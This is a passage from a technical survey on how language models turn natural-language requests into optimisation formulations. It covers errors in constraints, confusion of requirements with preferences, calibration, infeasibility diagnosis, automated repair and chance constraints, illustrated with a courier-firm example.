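| Missing unstated rule | A driver can start a new shift without a rest. |
| False equivalent | "Exactly one van per parcel" becomes "at most one". |
| Broken logical link | A van can carry parcels without counting as in use. |
| Wrong grouping | Eight hours is the limit for all drivers together. |
| Wrong direction or boundary | Pharmacies get their parcels after noon. |
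| Wrong strength | A tolerance of 15 minutes is entered as 15 hours. |
| Faulty scheduling structure | A van reaches its second stop before its first. |

This table has no separate class for confusing a requirement with a preference. Li and colleagues treat it as an error in the objective, because the penalty for violating a preference belongs there. A formulation can turn a requirement into a preference, or the reverse. In one of their examples, a chemical plant must never let a tank fall below a safety level, but the formulation only adds a penalty for the shortfall. In the other, a factory's production lines should be loaded as evenly as possible, but the formulation includes a constraint that the loads be exactly equal.

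To measure how common the broad categories of error are, Li and colleagues gave 484 problems to 13 models and had experts review all 6,292 formulations. The experts found errors in the variables in 18% of the formulations, in the program code in 11%, in the constraints in 9% and in the objective in 1.5%. They did not record the finer types of error, so we don't know how often the models confused requirements with preferences. Under this scheme, at most the 92 formulations with an objective error could contain that mistake. This low number isn't reassuring, because the problems came from existing benchmarks, and a model can hardly make that mistake when a problem states no preferences.

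The share of formulations with constraint errors ranged from 3.1% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 33.7% for ORLM, an older model trained specifically for optimisation. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they made too few mistakes on the 484 problems to justify the experts' time. The percentages therefore cover only mid-range and older models, and testing the strongest ones would require harder problems.

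The review also found that checking only the optimal value misses errors. Of the 4,788 formulations with the correct value, 580 (12%) contained an error. SIRL, which was trained with the solver's results as a reward, matched the correct value most often, in 90.3% of cases, but only 71.9% of its formulations were entirely correct. Kimi-K2.5, a general-purpose model, matched the value slightly less often, but 85.1% of its formulations were entirely correct. Rewarding a model for the correct value may teach it to reach that value without teaching it which constraints apply.

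### SoftOR, a test of requirements against preferences

SoftOR, the benchmark by Goel and colleagues, directly addresses the question of status. It has 355 problems in four parts. In 180 travel problems, adapted from the TravelPlanner dataset, the system has to combine transport, hotels and restaurants. In 85 problems from COMPASS, it has to pick one option from a list. LexiBench, which Goel and colleagues wrote themselves, has 75 problems with up to five ranks of preference. The remaining 15 problems are hospital rosters.

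Goel and colleagues' travel scheme has three levels: hard constraint, strong preference and weak preference. They base these levels on a distinction linguists make between what has to be the case ("must"), what the speaker plans to achieve ("plan to") and what the speaker wants ("would like"). Their list of weak expressions includes "wish" and "hope" but not "want", which would count as weak only by default.

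In all parts except the rosters, preferences have ranks, and the correct plan x is the solution of

lex min ( V₁(x), V₂(x), …, f(x) )
subject to the hard constraints

where V₁ is the total violation of the preferences in the highest rank, V₂ the total in the next rank, and f the cost. "Lex" is short for lexicographic, the order of words in a dictionary. The solver first makes V₁ as small as possible, uses V₂ only to choose among the plans that remain, and considers cost last. No saving can justify an additional violation. A system scores a point only if it matches the correct value at every rank and in the final cost.

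In ASTOR, the system Goel and colleagues propose, the language model writes the problem in a restricted formal language, and a fixed program then translates it into solver code. The formal language requires the model to declare each condition as either a hard constraint or a soft one with a rank or weight. The other systems included a language model that writes solver code directly, one that answers without a solver, and the multi-agent system Chain-of-Experts. All used Gemini 3.7 Flash, except on the rosters, where they used Gemini 3.8 Flash.

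| Share of problems solved correctly | ASTOR | Chain-of-Experts | Solver code | Answer without solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS (85) | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 56.5% |
| TravelPlanner (180) | 85.0% | 79.4% | 76.1% | 75.0% |
| LexiBench (75) | 92.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 5.3% |
| Hospital rosters (15) | 53.3% | 46.7% | 60.0% | 0% |
| All (355) | 88.5% | 84.8% | 83.7% | 52.7% |

Using a solver matters far more than which solver-based system is used. ASTOR solved 13 more of the 355 problems than Chain-of-Experts, but its lead depends on the underlying model. In a test on 45 of the problems, ASTOR led with GPT-5 and tied two other systems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, it solved only 26.7%, while writing solver code directly solved 44.4%.

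### Preferences lost to cost

ASTOR got six LexiBench problems wrong, and in five of them it chose a cheaper option that satisfied fewer preferences. It had combined violations and cost in one weighted sum, so a large enough saving could outweigh any preference. In one problem, a buyer has five equally important preferences for a laptop, and price matters only when choosing between laptops that satisfy the same number of them. ASTOR added the price to the number of unmet preferences and chose a laptop that satisfied three, although another satisfied four.

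It is easy to see how this happens. Suppose that the better laptop costs 900 and the other 850. The sums are then

1 + 900 = 901
2 + 850 = 852

and the solver picks the second, because one more unmet wish weighs no more than a single unit of currency. The language model had correctly classified all five wishes as preferences and then given them almost no weight. Its instructions had also told it to apply tie-breaks only after the preferences. In the sixth problem it reversed the ranking: the text named the wishes that the user would give up first, and ASTOR gave them the highest priority.

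Systems that wrote their own solver code tended to make the opposite mistake on LexiBench. They usually satisfied the right preferences but failed to choose the cheapest of the equally good plans. This mistake accounted for 5 of the 8 wrong answers from the system that wrote code directly, and 10 of the 12 from a version that reasoned step by step before writing code.

The hospital rosters show how hard it is to infer weights from words. The penalty attached to a preference is 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether a nurse "slightly prefers", "prefers" or "strongly prefers" a shift. The penalty for a missing nurse, described as "far more serious", is 100. The systems were given only the words and had to choose their own numbers. ASTOR found an optimal roster in 8 of the 15 cases and was at most four penalty points off in the others. When Goel and colleagues supplied the true weights, ASTOR found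 12 optimal rosters but failed outright on the other three cases. With the true weights, writing code directly produced 14 optimal rosters, up from 9.

### How often the status itself was wrong

For the 240 individual conditions in the travel problems, Goel and colleagues also report how often ASTOR confused the two kinds. It treated 17 of 124 preferences as hard (14%) and 5 of 116 hard constraints as preferences (4%). If it classified the rest correctly, the full count is:

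| | ASTOR: hard | ASTOR: preference |
|---|---|---|
| Hard in the answer key | 111 | 5 |
| Preference in the answer key | 17 | 107 |

ASTOR was thus about three times as likely to make a preference too strict as to make a requirement too lax. This is compatible with the earlier finding that models miss constraints more often than they add them, because a model may overlook conditions in a long technical description and still tend to enforce those it notices.

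Most of these mistakes did not affect the result. The extra strictness was harmless for 11 of the 17 preferences, and none of the five softened requirements led to a wrong answer. The softened requirements may have been harmless because preferences were ranked above cost. A solver that minimises cost last will satisfy a misclassified requirement whenever it can, unless a preference of equal or higher rank conflicts with it. With a weighted sum, like the one ASTOR wrote for the laptop, the solver would have broken the requirement whenever the saving in cost outweighed the penalty.

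SoftOR also makes the task easier than in real life, because the wording of its problems signals the priority of each condition. COMPASS problems list some conditions as "required" and others as "preferred but not required", and ASTOR solved 98.8% of them. In TravelPlanner the signal is only a verb or a similar expression, and ASTOR solved 85.0%. A lower score is expected when the wording is less explicit, but the two parts differ in other ways too, so wording doesn't explain the whole gap. Even in TravelPlanner, every problem contains an expression from the list. The courier's message has one "should" and two sentences with no such expression, and models may well do worse on requests like it. Goel and colleagues leave less explicit language to future work.

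### Sampling many formulations

ASTOR's classifications can serve as rough probabilities. Of the 128 conditions it classified as hard, 111 (87%) were hard. Of the 112 it classified as preferences, 5 (4%) were actually hard. A system with the same error rates could therefore report a 0.87 probability of being hard in place of "hard", and 0.04 in place of "preference". But it would assign 0.87 to every condition it classified as hard, whether the condition came from a clear order or a vague remark.

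A more discriminating method is to have the model formulate the same request many times and count the results. This requires a setting above zero for the *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Suppose that the courier firm's system produces 20 formulations, and the return to the depot appears as a hard constraint in 12, as a soft constraint in 5 and not at all in 3. The estimates are

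P(hard) = 12/20 = 0.60
P(soft) = 5/20 = 0.25
P(absent) = 3/20 = 0.15

The probability that R is binding is therefore 0.60. The other two figures matter when the firm decides whether to penalise a breach.

Twenty samples give only a rough estimate. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.11, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. A hundred samples would roughly halve the interval's width but take five times the compute.

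To count how many formulations include a constraint, the system must also recognise it in different forms. One formulation may include a line requiring every van's last stop to be the depot. Another may define every route as a round trip from the depot, which enforces the same requirement without a separate line. A program that searches only for that line would wrongly count the requirement as absent from the second formulation.

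The samples also show which judgements occur together, information that is lost if a system stores only the separate percentages. Suppose N is hard in 6 of the 20 formulations. If the two judgements were independent, both N and R would be hard in about 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of them. But the model may read the message as a list of strict orders in some samples and as a loose description in others. All 6 formulations with a hard N might then be among the 12 with a hard R, and the joint probability would be 30%.

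### Agreement is not accuracy

The confidence interval describes the share of hard readings that the model would produce if it sampled indefinitely. Taking more samples doesn't help establish whether the firm insists on the return to the depot. All the samples come from the same model and the same message, so a misunderstanding built into either will keep recurring.

In the aircraft landing problem studied by Refai and Ahmed, GPT-5 recovered 75% of the constraints under four of the six instructions, each time because it only partly enforced the gaps between aircraft. It recovered all of them under the other two. One of these instructions asked for several draft formulations, and the other split the task into stages. A majority vote over the six formulations would have chosen the incomplete version.

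Asking a model to compare its own drafts does not always help either. The same instruction helped GPT-5 with the landing problem but reduced LLaMA's recall to 0.33 on the assignment of aircraft. This method also differs from sampling, because the model writes all three drafts in one answer and has access to the earlier ones when writing the later ones.

If nearly all the courier companies in a model's training data bring their vans back at night, the model may write R as a hard constraint in 20 out of 20 samples, even though the courier firm's message doesn't specify whether its vans must return. If the firm's drivers take their vans home, all 20 samples are wrong. Agreement among samples shows only that the model interprets the wording consistently, although disagreement is still a useful warning that the wording is unclear.

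### Stated confidence and a second model

Asking the model for a numerical confidence rating takes less computation, but a general rating, like the one in OptiMUS-0.3, covers everything that might be wrong with a constraint. A low score for the eight-hour day could reflect doubt about its number, its scope or its status. Isolating doubt about its status requires asking the model what the user would accept, for example, "How likely is it that the firm would reject a plan in which a van stays out overnight?"

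Alternatively, the system can offer the model three answers, A for hard, B for soft and C for absent, and read off the probability the model assigns to each letter as its next word. This takes one short query instead of 20 formulations. With either method, however, requirements that score 70% are not guaranteed to be binding 70% of the time.

A second model can also judge the finished formulation, as in the OptArgus system. One agent passes the formulation to specialised reviewers for the objective, variables, constraints and code, and fixed rules then merge and rank their findings. Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single model given the same material and list of error types in one prompt. Both used DeepSeek-V3.2.

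| | Single model | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an error in a correct formulation | 52% | 15% |
| Named the right broad category first, for one planted error | 72% | 77% |
| Named the exact type first, for one planted error | 34% | 40% |
| F1 score for detecting any error in the 6,292 formulations | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| F1 score for constraint errors in the same formulations | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The F1 score, used here to measure error detection, combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. A reviewer that objects to half of all correct formulations is of little use, and dividing the work improved the results greatly. Even so, OptArgus named the exact error type first for only two in five of the planted errors.

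The reviewers also depended heavily on detailed guidance on when to report a problem and when not to. Without it, the F1 score for objective errors fell from 0.54 to 0.02. Those errors would include mistaking a preference for a requirement, or the reverse, so a model asked in general terms whether a formulation looks right may miss almost all such mistakes.

A second model used as a judge has the same limit as repeated sampling if the request is its only source of information about the problem. It can detect a dropped sentence or a reversed inequality, but when it reads "Vans come back to the depot", it has no more information about the firm's habits than the first model had. If the two models were trained on similar texts, they are also likely to interpret the sentence the same way.

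### Testing whether the probabilities are right

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so testing it requires requirements whose true status is known. Suppose a developer has 100 requirements that each appeared as hard in 12 of 20 samples. If about 60 of them are binding, the counts are well calibrated at this count. If only 45 are, the system should report 0.45 whenever it counts 12 out of 20. Repeating this for other counts would take several hundred labelled requirements in total.

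Good calibration isn't enough to make a probability useful. In the travel problems, 116 of the 240 conditions were hard, or 48%. A system that gave each of them a probability of 0.48 would be perfectly calibrated and of no help to anyone. The *Brier score* penalises this. It is the mean of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the condition is hard and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. A constant 0.48 scores 0.25. ASTOR's verdicts, taken as certainties of 1 and 0, score 0.092, and replacing them with 0.87 and 0.04 lowers this to 0.081. Most of the value comes from separating requirements from preferences in the first place, and the adjusted probabilities add a little more. The last figure is slightly flattering, since the same 240 conditions supply both the probabilities and the test.

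None of the three studies tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy when it judges a requirement to be hard, soft or absent. SoftOR labels requirements as hard or soft, but Goel and colleagues ran each system once per problem at temperature zero, so they had no probabilities to compare with the labels. Refai and Ahmed used a temperature of 0.1 and did not ask about confidence. The experts who reviewed formulations for Li and colleagues recorded errors but not whether each requirement was hard, soft or absent.

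Even a calibration test on SoftOR wouldn't quite measure whether a system's probabilities match what users mean. In the travel problems, the label "hard" comes mostly from a list of expressions, and users don't choose their words by that list. A system could therefore be perfectly calibrated on these labels and still be wrong about users. The courier firm would need to know how often people who write "should get theirs by noon" would reject a late delivery, and only those people can supply the labels. Any method that relies on the probabilities, such as a chance constraint, can't be more reliable than they are.

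### Listing the plausible readings

*Conformal prediction* is a general statistical technique that returns a set of possible answers, guaranteed to contain the true one with at least a chosen probability, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. It would apply to the status of requirements as follows.

The developer collects n requirements whose status is known and samples formulations for each. Every requirement gets a score of

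s = 1 − share of samples with the true status

so a high score means that the model mostly chose the wrong status. If the answer set may miss the truth with probability α, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes as the threshold q the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new requirement, the system then keeps every status whose share of the samples is at least 1 − q.

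With 99 known requirements and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.80, the system keeps every status with at least 20% of the samples. For the return to the depot, it keeps "hard" (60%) and "soft" (25%) and drops "absent" (15%). The resulting set is {hard, soft}, so the system can't rule out either reading at this level of reliability. When several statuses remain, as here, it has a reason to ask the user; when only one remains, it can write the constraint without further checks.

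The guarantee holds even when the model is poor. A poor model has higher scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets larger. In the worst case, the set for every requirement contains all three possibilities. A developer would notice such large sets at once, but could not tell overconfident percentages from accurate ones by looking at them.

The guarantee assumes that the new requirement comes from the same source as the known ones. If the developer's examples are travel requests full of "must" and "would like", the 90% guarantee may not hold for a dispatcher's notes. The guarantee also applies to only one requirement at a time. For the three requirements in the courier's message, the probability that all three sets contain the truth could be as low as 70%.

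The 90% is an average over all requirements, so the sets can be wrong more often on rare cases. If only 5% of the sentences that look like requirements are really descriptions, the sets could leave out "absent" every time and still reach 90%. The courier's sentence about the vans might be one of these descriptions. The developer can prevent this omission by calculating a separate threshold for each status, but that needs enough known examples of each, including sentences that someone mistook for a requirement.

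## What happens when every candidate constraint is treated as binding

The probability that a candidate constraint is real affects the plan only if the system uses it. In OptiMUS-0.3, for example, the solver must satisfy everything the model has recorded as a constraint. Enforcing every candidate constraint can make a plan far more expensive than necessary or leave the solver with no feasible plan, even though this approach looks cautious.

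### How added constraints shrink the choice

Let S be the feasible set and C the set of plans that satisfy one further constraint. Adding that constraint reduces the feasible set to S ∩ C, the plans that belong to both. Every plan in S ∩ C was already in S, so

lowest cost in S ∩ C ≥ lowest cost in S

Adding a constraint to a cost-minimisation problem can't lower the optimal cost. Let S be the set of feasible plans and C the set of plans that satisfy the new constraint. The cost stays the same if the best plan in S is also in C, and no plan is left if S ∩ C is empty. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses this rule to test solver programs. If deleting a constraint makes the reported optimum worse, the program or the way it reads the solver's output must be faulty.

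For the courier firm, the cheapest plan depends on which of the eight-hour day (H), the noon deadline (N) and the return to the depot (R) the solver enforces:

| Constraints enforced | Cheapest plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | E | 800 |
| H | E | 800 |
| N | C | 900 |
| R | D | 950 |
| H and N | C | 900 |
| N and R | D | 950 |
| H and R | B | 1,000 |
| H, N and R | A | 1,600 |

Adding N costs nothing if the solver already enforces R alone, 100 if it enforces H alone, and 600 if it enforces both.

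Longer requests make it more likely that at least one enforced constraint is spurious. If a model extracts 20 candidates and each has an independent 90% chance of being binding, the chance that all 20 are binding is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

### Three simple policies

Enforcing all three constraints gives plan A, at 1,600, or no plan if the firm can't hire a van. Plan A is the cheapest acceptable plan only if the firm really insists on all three, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 17%. Otherwise, at least one cheaper plan would have been acceptable.

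A system could instead enforce only the constraints that are more likely than not to be binding. These are H and R, so the solver chooses plan B. A third policy is to enforce none of the three and require only that the parcels arrive, which leads to plan E. The last column of the table below adds the average damage from breaking binding requirements, using the probabilities and damages given for the courier firm at the start.

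| Policy | Plan | Cost | Chance of breaking a binding requirement | Cost plus average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce everything | A | 1,600 | 0% | 1,600 |
| Enforce what is more likely than not | B | 1,000 | 30% | 1,300 |
| Enforce nothing | E | 800 | 72% | 1,400 |

Enforcing every candidate constraint ranks last in this example, but other figures would give a different order. Enforcing none does fairly well only because plan E happens to respect the eight-hour day. If plan D had cost 750 instead of 950, the solver would have chosen it and broken the requirement the firm is most likely to have.

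The more-likely-than-not rule has a different weakness: it ignores the damage. If the probability of H were 0.45, the rule would drop H, keep R and choose plan D at 950. This would save 50 compared with plan B but cause average damage of 0.45 × 5,000 = 2,250.

### When supply must equal demand

The company behind the Gurobi solver describes an invented constraint in its advice on modelling with language models. The request in Gurobi's *I blindly assume that supply and demand are equal* is to redistribute supplies among seven distribution centres at the lowest cost. One centre has 97 units and needs 119, another has 458 and needs 275, and a third has 473 and needs only 36. A language model might write

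units sent − units received = stock − need, for every centre

The seven equations can all hold only if the total stock equals the total need. Adding them up gives zero on the left, because every transfer counts once as sent and once as received, and the total stock minus the total need on the right. A single surplus unit therefore makes the problem infeasible, even though a surplus ought to make the task easier.

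The firm asked only that every centre end up with at least what it needs, but each equation also forbids any excess. Replacing "=" with "≤" would keep the firm's requirement and remove the added one. Gurobi suggests adding "Note that supply and demand are not equal" to the request, but the user has to understand the cause before thinking of this. Gurobi describes this as a mistake that models are prone to make, but gives no figures on how often they make it.

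### Finding the constraints that conflict

If a problem is infeasible, an analyst usually starts by looking for a small group of constraints that conflict. An *irreducible infeasible subset*, or IIS, is a set of constraints that no plan can satisfy together, although some plan satisfies the rest if we remove any one of them. Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *OptiChat*, mention several methods of finding one. The deletion filter, which Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991, is easy to carry out by hand:

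1. Start with the full, infeasible list of constraints.
2. Take one constraint out and check whether any plan satisfies the others.
3. If no plan does, leave the constraint out for good, because the conflict exists without it. If some plan does, put the constraint back.
4. Go through the whole list in this way. The constraints that remain form an IIS.

Suppose the courier firm has only its own vans, so plans B to E are available. We can add a fourth candidate constraint, L, to show how the filter discards one. L requires vans to leave after 6 a.m., and every plan satisfies it.

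| Taken out | Still enforced | Plan that satisfies them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | H, N and R | none | L stays out |
| H | N and R | D | H goes back |
| N | H and R | B | N goes back |
| R | H and N | C | R goes back |

The IIS consists of H, N and R, and the filter needed one check per constraint to find it. If a problem contains several separate conflicts, the filter finds only one of them, and the order of the list determines which. The analyst then has to resolve that conflict and run the filter again.

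This example treats two further constraints as given, but a solver would normally include them in the IIS. One requires every parcel to reach its address, and without it the vans could stay at the depot. The other limits the firm to its own vans, and without it the firm could carry out plan A. The conflict may therefore come from a shortage of vans rather than from the model misreading the message.

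### Which constraint is at fault?

An irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS) shows which constraints conflict, but not which of them is spurious, because removing any one of them resolves the conflict. *OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) gives a supply chain example in which an IIS contains a stock equation and a capacity limit. The model may understate the capacity, overstate the demand or have the wrong delivery time, and each mistake needs a different correction.

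A conflict can still change the probabilities. Suppose the dispatcher knows that the firm's own vans are enough to meet its real requirements. Then H, N and R can't all be binding, which rules out a case with a probability of 0.171. The probability of N falls to

(0.30 − 0.171) / (1 − 0.171) ≈ 0.16

The same calculation gives 0.52 for R and 0.94 for H. The noon deadline is now the constraint most likely to be spurious, but only because it was the least certain to begin with. If all three had started with the same probability, they would still be equally likely to be spurious. The calculation also depends on what the dispatcher knows about the vans. If the firm may have asked for the impossible, perhaps none of the three is spurious.

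### Explaining and repairing conflicts with language models

Software for explaining infeasible problems is much older than language models. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) traces it to ANALYZE, a 1980s expert system that accepted only its own syntax. The paper introduces a chatbot for the same purpose. The current version of the chatbot, OptiChat, reads code written by an optimisation expert. Gurobi finds the IIS, and GPT-4 explains it in ordinary language and discusses possible changes with the user.

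Chen and colleagues consider two ways to make the problem feasible again. The program can delete constraints from the IIS until a solution exists, or it can give constraints slack variables, which measure how much a plan violates them, and minimize the total slack. They prefer slack because each constraint reflects an important aspect of the problem and a practitioner can't always do without it. That assumption is reasonable for an expert's code, but a language model may have invented some of its constraints, and the right repair is to delete those.

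The smallest change also may not be the one the user would choose. If the firm could resolve its conflict with 20 minutes of overtime or by reaching a pharmacy 45 minutes late, minimising total slack would select the overtime, even though H is much more likely than N to be binding. Chen and colleagues note that slacks could be weighted differently. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) criticises most existing methods for making minimal adjustments and often overlooking what users prefer.

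Chen and colleagues report that OptiChat answered accurately on a dataset they compiled to test explanations of existing optimisation models. Such a test cannot show whether those models match what the user wants.

OptiRepair lets a language model repair a faulty optimisation problem. Ao and colleagues generated 976 supply-chain problems with a known solution and planted one of ten kinds of error in each. Nine of the ten kinds make the problem infeasible. The language model has up to 20 steps to make the problem solvable. It can request an IIS (a minimal set of conflicting constraints), relax or delete constraints, and change numbers. A second stage then applies five checks from inventory theory, such as whether orders swing wildly from one period to the next.

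On 284 test problems, 22 general-purpose models available by early 2026 made the problem solvable in 27.6% of cases on average, and the best of them did so in 53.9%. Two small models that Ao and colleagues had trained for the task both reached 97.2%. These two were trained on the same ten kinds of error used in the test, so the comparison gives little evidence about other kinds. The general-purpose models did best when the IIS directly identified the cause. When the error had inflated demand or shifted a time index, the IIS was misleading, and even the leading general-purpose models produced a sound repair in at most 7% of cases.

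According to Ao and colleagues, roughly one in four of the general-purpose models' feasible repairs failed the checks from inventory theory. Three of the 22 models failed mainly because they did not follow the required output format. Among the other 19, the average failure rate was about 13%. The best trained pipeline produced a feasible and sound repair in 81.7% of all cases, compared with 42.2% for the best general-purpose models.

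A repair can make a problem solvable and still produce a wasteful plan, as in Gurobi's example of seven distribution centres. If the network has a surplus, deleting any one of the seven equations makes the problem solvable, but the other six centres must still end up with exactly what they need. The solver therefore sends the entire surplus to the centre whose equation was deleted, and the firm pays to transport hundreds of units that nobody needs.

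Deleting a real requirement is worse. For the courier firm, a repair program could delete H, N or R, and in each case the solver would find an optimal plan using the firm's own vans. Deleting H would give plan D, with an average damage of 0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750. This would count as a success if the program only had to restore feasibility. The additional checks in OptiRepair prevent some such errors, but Ao and colleagues wrote them specifically for inventories, so other fields would need their own.

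### A missing constraint gives no warning

An invented constraint that makes the problem infeasible at least prompts someone to look for a mistake, but if a constraint is missing, the solver returns an optimal plan as usual. Peran and colleagues cite an estimate that only 21 to 31% of failures are pure coding errors, which a system can correct by passing error messages back to the language model.

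As GPT-5's diet problem showed, a correct optimal value doesn't prove that all the constraints are there. In another test by Refai and Ahmed, a language model had to assign aircraft to routes. It missed two of the four constraints, the capacity limit and the rule restricting certain variables to 0 or 1, but the optimal value was still correct. Li and Hai took 326 correct formulations of short word problems and deleted one constraint at a time to produce 846 faulty versions. Of these, 42% still had the correct optimal value.

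Li and Hai also built a set of tests that never raises a false alarm on a correct formulation. The tests change the numbers in a problem and check whether the optimum responds as theory requires. For example, adding capacity must never make the optimum worse. The tests detected 43% of the deletions when they had the correct list of constraints as a reference. Without that list they detected none, because a formulation with a missing constraint is still internally consistent.

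In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) accept some false alarms in order to detect missing constraints. A language model first lists the constraints it expects from the request. For each one, the system changes the relevant number drastically, such as by cutting a capacity to a thousandth, and solves the problem again. If the optimal value changes by less than 5%, the constraint is probably missing. To test for N, the system could move the courier firm's deadline from noon to one minute after the vans leave. If the cost of the best plan stays the same, the program probably contains no deadline. The system assumes that the program should contain one because the language model listed it.

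When Li and Hai reproduced this test, it detected 87% of the deleted constraints but also wrongly flagged 55% of the correct formulations. Such false positives can occur because drastically cutting a capacity limit that is far from active may not change the optimum, for example when another limit is stricter.

ReLoop shows that a successful run is weak evidence of a correct formulation. Lian and colleagues wrote 190 retail problems in which stock, shelf life, storage and delivery times interact. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a program with a feasible solution for 91.1% of them, but only one problem (0.5%) had the correct optimal value. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a feasible solution for 72.1% and the correct value for 22.6%. With the full ReLoop procedure, Claude's shares rose to 100% and 31.1%.

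All of Claude's gain in correct values came from instructions to work in stages, from understanding the problem to checking the code. With those instructions alone, 178 programs produced a feasible solution, and 59 of them had the correct value. Adding recovery from crashes and infeasibility, along with tests for missing parts, raised the number of feasible solutions to 190 but left the number of correct values at 59. With DeepSeek, the recovery step produced 84 more feasible solutions but only 4 more correct values. Most of these repairs therefore replaced an obvious failure with a wrong value, which is harder to notice. The tests were more useful on MAMO-ComplexLP, a benchmark of simpler problems, where they raised Claude's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%.

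Missing and invented constraints are equally easy to detect when there is a second formulation to compare against. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's program with the mathematics the model wrote beforehand, searching for a plan that one version allows and the other forbids. If only the program allows the plan, the program is missing a constraint, and if only the mathematics allows it, the program has added one. The comparison can't detect a requirement that both versions omit. After repair, program and mathematics matched in 88.2% of cases, up from 43.2%, but only 40.2% of all outputs both matched and had the correct answer.

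Many invented constraints produce no warning either. If the courier firm can hire a van, the solver enforces H, N and R and returns plan A as a normal optimum. Nothing in its output suggests that the firm may be paying 600 for a deadline it doesn't care about. An inactive invented constraint doesn't even raise the cost, so it may go unnoticed until the figures change.

### The case for enforcing everything

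A plan that meets every candidate constraint is acceptable whichever of them turn out to be binding. This is valuable when a violation would do irreversible harm, such as an accident caused by an exhausted driver. However, it protects only against uncertainty about which candidates are binding. The plan may still break a requirement that the model failed to extract, or one that it extracted with the wrong number or scope.

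If plan A cost less than 1,300, it would be better than plan B on average, and the firm could enforce all three constraints without finding out which are binding.

Enforcing every candidate constraint also assumes that it is safe to have no plan when the constraints conflict. That may be true for a chemical plant that the operator can shut down until someone resolves the conflict. But if the courier firm has no plan in the morning, the pharmacies get nothing by noon, and trying to meet a possible deadline has made the delay longer. A hospital without a roster has a similar problem.

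Strict plans are easier to correct if a dispatcher reviews them, because a bill of 1,600 and a request for an extra van are easier to notice than one late pharmacy among 40 deliveries. To correct the plan, the dispatcher needs a list of the enforced constraints, enough time before the vans leave and the authority to make changes. The advantage disappears if an automatic repair program responds to the infeasibility first, because it may delete the eight-hour-day constraint and give the dispatcher a plan that looks normal.

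## Limiting the probability of breaking a real requirement: chance constraints

The courier firm can decide how much risk to accept, rather than enforcing every candidate constraint or none. For example, it could allow a plan at most a 10% chance of breaking a real requirement, and let the solver find the cheapest plan within that limit. This limit is called a *chance constraint*. Optimisation specialists have long used chance constraints for uncertain data, such as demand or driving times. The same mathematics works when it is uncertain whether a requirement exists at all, but the result is much harder to test.

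### Chance constraints for uncertain data

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance constraints in 1959. If x is the plan and ξ stands for data that are still unknown at the time of planning, a chance constraint has the form

P( g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the highest acceptable probability of violating the constraint g.

A baker, for example, may want to run out of bread on no more than 5% of days. If daily demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 20, it stays below 100 + 1.645 × 20 ≈ 133 loaves on 95% of days. The chance constraint then becomes "bake at least 133 loaves", which any solver can handle. The baker can also adjust the risk gradually by changing the number of loaves, since 126 are enough on 90% of days and 147 on 99%.

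In *DAOpt*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) had language models formulate problems with uncertain data. They replaced the fixed numbers in standard word problems with historical records and tested each resulting plan on newly generated data. The formulations optimise for the average or the worst case and contain no chance constraints, but the test measures how often a plan satisfies all its constraints, which is the probability a chance constraint controls. Plans based on average values satisfied all constraints in only 27 to 40% of test cases, depending on the language model and the prompt. The best version of DAOpt, which guards against the worst of several plausible probability distributions, reached 71% with DeepSeek-V3 and 80% with GPT-4o. With either model, however, the system found a valid solution for only 31% of the problems.

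In these problems, stock clearly has to cover demand, and only the size of the demand is uncertain. The meaning of the courier's message is uncertain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call the first kind *empirical uncertainty*, a lack of knowledge about the world. They call the second *specification uncertainty*, which exists when people could in principle write down exactly what they want but have not yet taken the time. Someone at the courier firm could presumably say within a minute whether the noon deadline is binding, whereas nobody could say what tomorrow's demand for bread will be.

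This difference affects how we can test and reduce the risk. Zhu and colleagues can generate as many new demand figures as they like, but the courier firm meant only one thing by "should". Safety margins don't help either, because the risk changes only when a plan goes from respecting a candidate constraint to breaking it. A plan that gets the pharmacies their parcels at 12:30 has the same 30% chance of breaking a binding deadline as one that gets them there at 5 p.m., and aiming for 11:30 offers no extra protection against the doubt about what "should" meant.

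### Giving each constraint a probability of being real

In 1993, Fargier and Lang published the idea of giving each constraint a probability of belonging to the real problem. *A constraint satisfaction framework for decision under uncertainty* (Fargier, Lang and colleagues, 2013, the online edition of a paper from the 1990s) builds on this idea. It separates the variables that the planner controls from parameters that the outside world sets. For the courier firm, the parameters are whether the eight-hour day (H), the noon deadline (N) and the return to the depot (R) are binding. These three parameters define eight possible problems, one of which is the real problem. A plan's value is the total probability of the problems it solves.

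Their example is a dinner for three guests who may or may not come. Grandgousier won't eat beef, Gargantua drinks only red wine, Pantagruel eats only fish, and the host refuses to serve red wine with fish. The guests come independently, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. Red wine with turkey is the best choice. It fails only if Pantagruel comes, so it has a 50% chance of success. White wine with fish fails whenever Gargantua comes, so it has only a 10% chance.

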